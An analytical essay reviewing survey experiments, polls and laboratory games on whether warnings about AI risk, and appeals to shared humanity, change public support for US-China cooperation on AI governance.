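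GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports one effect that stood out, a 27% reduction in agreement with military investment after people read the war-risk message. The change is smaller than that percentage suggests. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the published answers imply that the average fell from about 0.61 to 0.45. They also compared three messages on two statements. If those six comparisons were independent, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one statistically significant result by luck.

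The common-humanity message had no such effect, although it described the same accidents. Hawking's hopeful ending may have calmed readers, they may have found Musk more persuasive on this subject, or the difference may be due to chance. The two articles differed in speaker and mood as well as in their mention of civilization, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the referent object. A cleaner experiment would describe a single accident and separately vary whether it endangers Americans or everyone and whether the danger comes from China or from the technology.

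Most respondents did not treat military investment and cooperation, the policies behind Sears's two competing narratives, as alternatives. Support for one was almost uncorrelated with support for the other (−0.05), and the correlation was still very weak among readers of the war-risk message (−0.12). Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people who warn about an arms race need to explain that the two policies may conflict.

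All of this evidence predates current AI. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, respondents put the chance that AI would cause widespread harm within ten years at 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of fifteen global risks. In the full report, GovAI (2019), 12% expected much more capable AI to be extremely bad for humanity and possibly cause extinction. People who have since used chatbots and read about escaped AI agents might well respond differently to the same articles.

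### When the message is about China

A more forceful national message can change what Americans want. In a September 2023 experiment with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, researchers showed some participants a summary of intelligence reports on China. The summary warned that the risk of conflict was higher than at any time since the end of the Cold War, and described China's military ambitions, theft of information and trade subsidies. The researchers attributed it to the Biden administration for some readers, and to the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts for others.

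Readers became more willing to raise military spending, restrict scientific exchange with China, reduce trade and support American companies in strategic industries. Supporters of both parties moved in the same direction, even when the warning came from the other party's president. In an earlier version of the experiment in 2019, the political scientist Rachel Myrick found signs that a warning from Trump pushed the parties further apart. By 2023, the parties largely agreed that China was a threat, which may explain the different result.

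The warning united Democrats and Republicans on policy but did not make them like or trust each other more. That unity would also make international cooperation harder, because an American who wants to restrict scientific exchange with China will probably be suspicious of joint research on AI safety too.

The 2023 participants read a list of specific accusations and then wrote down their thoughts about it, which reinforced the message, while Zhang and Dafoe's readers saw a short article and went straight to the questions. Nobody in the 2023 experiment read an equally detailed account of a danger that Americans and Chinese shared. The results therefore don't show that national messages are inherently stronger than appeals to humanity.

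Rivalry can also reduce support for cooperation that benefits both sides. Schweinberger (2022) reports parallel experiments in China and the United States on economic cooperation between the two countries. The results supported the argument that people worry about which country gains more, and that citizens of a declining power worry about this more than citizens of a rising one. This is close to Sears's idea that a shifting balance of power favours the national narrative, although trade differs from survival because a country can recover from a bad trade deal.

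### Warnings of extinction

Campaigners want to know which warnings make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them, while existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and his co-authors give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more readily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. The third is the most convincing. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming dangerously attached to a chatbot, and the researchers point out that online searches for "AI regulation" rose when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low when the Center for AI Safety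 released its statement and during the Bletchley summit.

The evidence for the first reason is weaker. It relies on terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of death defend their existing view of the world. Many laboratories jointly repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and did not find the effect.

Films and campaigns about nuclear war did move people, which is a counterexample to the idea that extinction messages are weak. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that nuclear war was less abstract than extinction from AI. People in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If this is right, extinction messages about AI are not weak mainly because they say all of humanity is in danger. People may respond weakly because no AI disaster has given them anything to picture, and one serious accident could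 change that.

The test also did not measure support for cooperation between rivals. A person worried about their job might join a campaign for regulation at home and have no view on an agreement with China. Respondents to a separate June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% of people say they worry about losing control of AI. Many people apparently accept the warning without treating it as urgent, much as Americans and Russians did with nuclear war.

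### What people in the two countries want

Opinion surveys measure the views people already hold, not how a message would change them. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 people in the spring of 2025. In it, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same proportion rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China, so RAND suggests that the worry reflects general views of China more than fears about AI.

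The desire for leadership looks weaker in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults that June. In it, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. The two surveys used different scales, so the lower figure does not prove that opinion shifted. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider leadership extremely or very important (54% to 34%), and people aged 65 and over were more likely to do so than those under 30 (56% to 26%).

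More Americans thought China was ahead in AI (36%) than thought the United States was (12%), and a third were unsure. This belief could make it harder to win support for restraint, because people who think they are losing a race may see slowing down as surrender. Zhang and Dafoe warned in 2019 that exaggerating China's abilities could increase tension.

Leadership can also seem less important when pollsters ask about something else. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a survey in which more Americans supported guardrails on AI than thought it important to lead China in technology. A coalition of artists' organizations that campaigns on AI and copyright commissioned the survey, so the result should be treated with some caution. The result is compatible with the other polls, since a person can want both guardrails and leadership.

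The best recent evidence that covers both China and the United States comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in those two countries, Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain. Each person repeatedly chose between two invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Comparing the choices let them estimate how much each feature mattered on its own.

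Safety mattered most. Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. They also preferred international rules to national ones, but this preference was only about a quarter as strong. It was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing.

China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for an AI race, were the exceptions. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg think people in leading countries may be less willing to accept international control because of their country's competitive position. Chinese respondents might also think of international rules as rules written by the West, in which case their answers would be weak evidence of how they would view a bargain between equals.

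Fear and internationalism seem to affect different choices. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. People who already wanted their country to work with others on global problems, even if that meant giving up some sovereignty, had a stronger preference for international rules. A campaign that convinces people AI is dangerous might therefore increase demand for safety rules at home without doing much to increase demand for international ones.

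Some evidence from China suggests that people can want cooperation on AI without fearing extinction. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students in April 2024 at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which educate many of China's future leaders. The students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. About 17% thought AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. But 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

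The students had many other reasons to want cooperation, such as fear of misinformation or of political tension. They may also have given the answer their government would like, a problem Corvino and Li acknowledge. Respondents had to give their WeChat account names to be paid, and the question about the United States was among the more political. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. When the students ranked only the dangers of AI, existential risk got the second-most first choices, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

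Low concern about extinction from AI also appears in the United States, where a 2023 survey with a nearly identical question put AI last among the causes of extinction. The students differed more from Americans in their optimism. Of the students, 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 35% supported a six-month pause on large systems, compared with 51% or more in American polls a year earlier. A warning that relies on an existing fear of AI would probably fail with this audience.

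Two experiments posted on an online forum tested whether thought exercises could shift Americans' attitudes. One had participants consider whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI. The other had them imagine being a president deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise noticeably increased support for international cooperation, but with only 39 and 40 participants, the experiments could have detected only a very large effect.

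### Games with a shared disaster

In surveys, an answer costs the respondent nothing. Laboratory games about a common danger use real money, so cooperation has a price.

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the best-known of these games in 2008. Players in groups of six each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, everyone risked losing that money. The researchers set the risk at 90% for some groups, 50% for others and 10% for the rest.

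A player who gives a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. A player who gives nothing in a group that fails expects to keep €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Success is therefore in a player's financial interest only at 90% risk. Five of the ten groups reached the target at 90%, one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

This supports the view that governments need to be convinced a danger is real, because groups cooperated more when disaster was more likely. But a shared danger isn't enough. Half the groups failed even at a risk of 90%, when everyone knew the odds and success was in every player's interest. Players also had a reason to cooperate without caring about each other, because each stood to lose their own money. The game is evidence about belief and self-interest, and it doesn't show whether an appeal to humanity would have helped the groups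 that failed.

The players in that game knew exactly how much they had to give. In experiments published in 2012 and 2014, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg made that amount uncertain for some groups. Most groups that knew the amount needed to prevent disaster avoided it, but groups that knew only a wide range for that amount nearly always failed. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did much less harm.

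A simplified example shows the difference. Suppose ten players each have 20 chips, giving up a chip costs 50 cents, and a disaster costs every player €15. If the players know that 150 chips will prevent the disaster and they have promised exactly that many, a player who holds back one chip saves 50 cents but loses €15, so nobody has a reason to cheat.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Holding back one chip raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This costs the player 15 cents on average but saves 50, so the player holds it back. The other nine players also lose 15 cents each, which leaves the group as a whole worse off. Every player has the same incentive, so contributions collapse. Uncertainty about the threshold has turned a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in the illustrative game of two racing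 states.

Better science can help, but only if it narrows the range enough. If researchers narrowed it to 145–155 chips, holding back one chip could raise the risk by ten percentage points and cost the player €1.50, so players would keep their promises. With these numbers, the range has to be narrower than 30 chips before players do better by keeping their promises than by breaking them, so narrowing it from 100 chips to 50 would not help. In their 2014 experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line. Groups usually avoided disaster when the range was narrower than this and almost always failed when it was wider.

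This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows at what point AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Researchers disagree about which abilities matter, how close current systems are and whether there is a sharp threshold. A government that sincerely fears for humanity can still convince itself that one more slightly better model will probably be safe, and so can each of its rivals. A general warning that AI threatens everyone would not remove the temptation to build that model, because it does not specify where to stop.

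Cooperation may be harder with AI than in the game in one respect. The players' contributions were added together, so a player who gave more could make up for one who gave less. With AI, a single developer might cross the threshold even if all the others held back.

Governments could try to replace the unknown threshold with one they choose themselves. The scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed something like this when they asked for red lines. Governments would still not know where the real danger starts, but if crossing a red line brought a certain and severe penalty, they would know what would happen if they went one step further. The penalty would have to deter them as the known disaster deters players in the game. If no one enforced the line, governments would be as uncertain as before.

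The United States and China also start from unequal positions. In 2011, Alessandro Tavoni, Dannenberg and others ran a related game in which some players began with less money. Unequal groups reached the target less often. When players could announce what they intended to give, more groups succeeded, and the rich players in successful groups tended to give more. This offers some support for talks in which each side states its intentions. However, these players could see what everyone had given after each round, whereas a government that announces restraint in AI can hide much of what it does.

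### Feeling part of humanity

Psychologists have studied whether enemies become friendlier when they start to see themselves as one larger group. The classic study is Muzafer Sherif's 1954 experiment at a summer camp in Oklahoma. Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys into two groups and let them compete until they became hostile. Then they created problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that would not start. After solving several of these together, the boys got on much better.

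The boys in the study were similar children at the same camp, and adults arranged events around them. This limits what the study can show about other rivals, though people sometimes cite it as proof that a common threat unites them. The boys' relations also improved through doing useful jobs together, without anyone lecturing them about what they had in common. If anything in the study carries over to governments, it is probably the value of practical joint tasks, like reporting AI incidents.

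Evidence from several nations is rarer. Nancy Buchan and colleagues (2011) had people in the United States, Russia, Iran, Italy, Argentina and South Africa divide money between themselves, a local pool and a worldwide one. People who identified more strongly with the world gave more to the worldwide pool, even after the researchers accounted for how much each person expected others to give. So a sense of belonging to humanity may matter separately from trust. But the researchers measured this feeling rather than creating it, so generous people may just be more likely to say that they identify with the world. Participants also did not have to choose whether to help a named rival.

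In experiments published in 2012 by Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues, participants who thought about the worldwide effects of climate change became less supportive of war, but mainly when the researchers had first reminded them of death. Because this result depends on a theory whose classic experiment many laboratories failed to repeat, it only weakly supports the idea that a common danger makes enemies more peaceful.

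### From respondents to governments

Even if a large new experiment found that an appeal to humanity made Americans much more willing to cooperate with China, the American government might ignore their views. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans preferred safety to innovation and government rules to industry ones, while their government's approach favoured innovation and left much of the regulation to companies. Voters put little pressure on a government over a policy they support only mildly and rarely think about.

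Agreeing with a message in a survey also does not amount to accepting a securitization in the theory's sense. A respondent reads one article and answers a few questions, while the audiences that can grant a mandate hear a warning many times, from people they trust and from people who dispute it. Zhang and Dafoe did not ask respondents to accept an extraordinary measure, such as letting foreign inspectors into American data centres. Asking that would better test whether people think survival is at stake.

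The best reason to take ordinary respondents seriously is that leaders may react much as they do. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer reviewed experiments on both leaders and the public, and concluded in 2022 that the two groups usually respond similarly to the same information. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, too, well-educated people with high incomes and senior jobs did not differ significantly from others in their preference between national and international rules. But these respondents were not negotiating with a rival government, and a minister has secret intelligence, advisers and a career to consider.

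Most of the message experiments also used American participants, which is a serious gap because the question involves two powers. Researchers could learn more by giving current or recent American and Chinese officials the same account of an AI accident, then asking each group what it would do and what it would expect the other group to do. The answers about the other group may be more useful, because a government that expects its rival to race has little reason to hold back.
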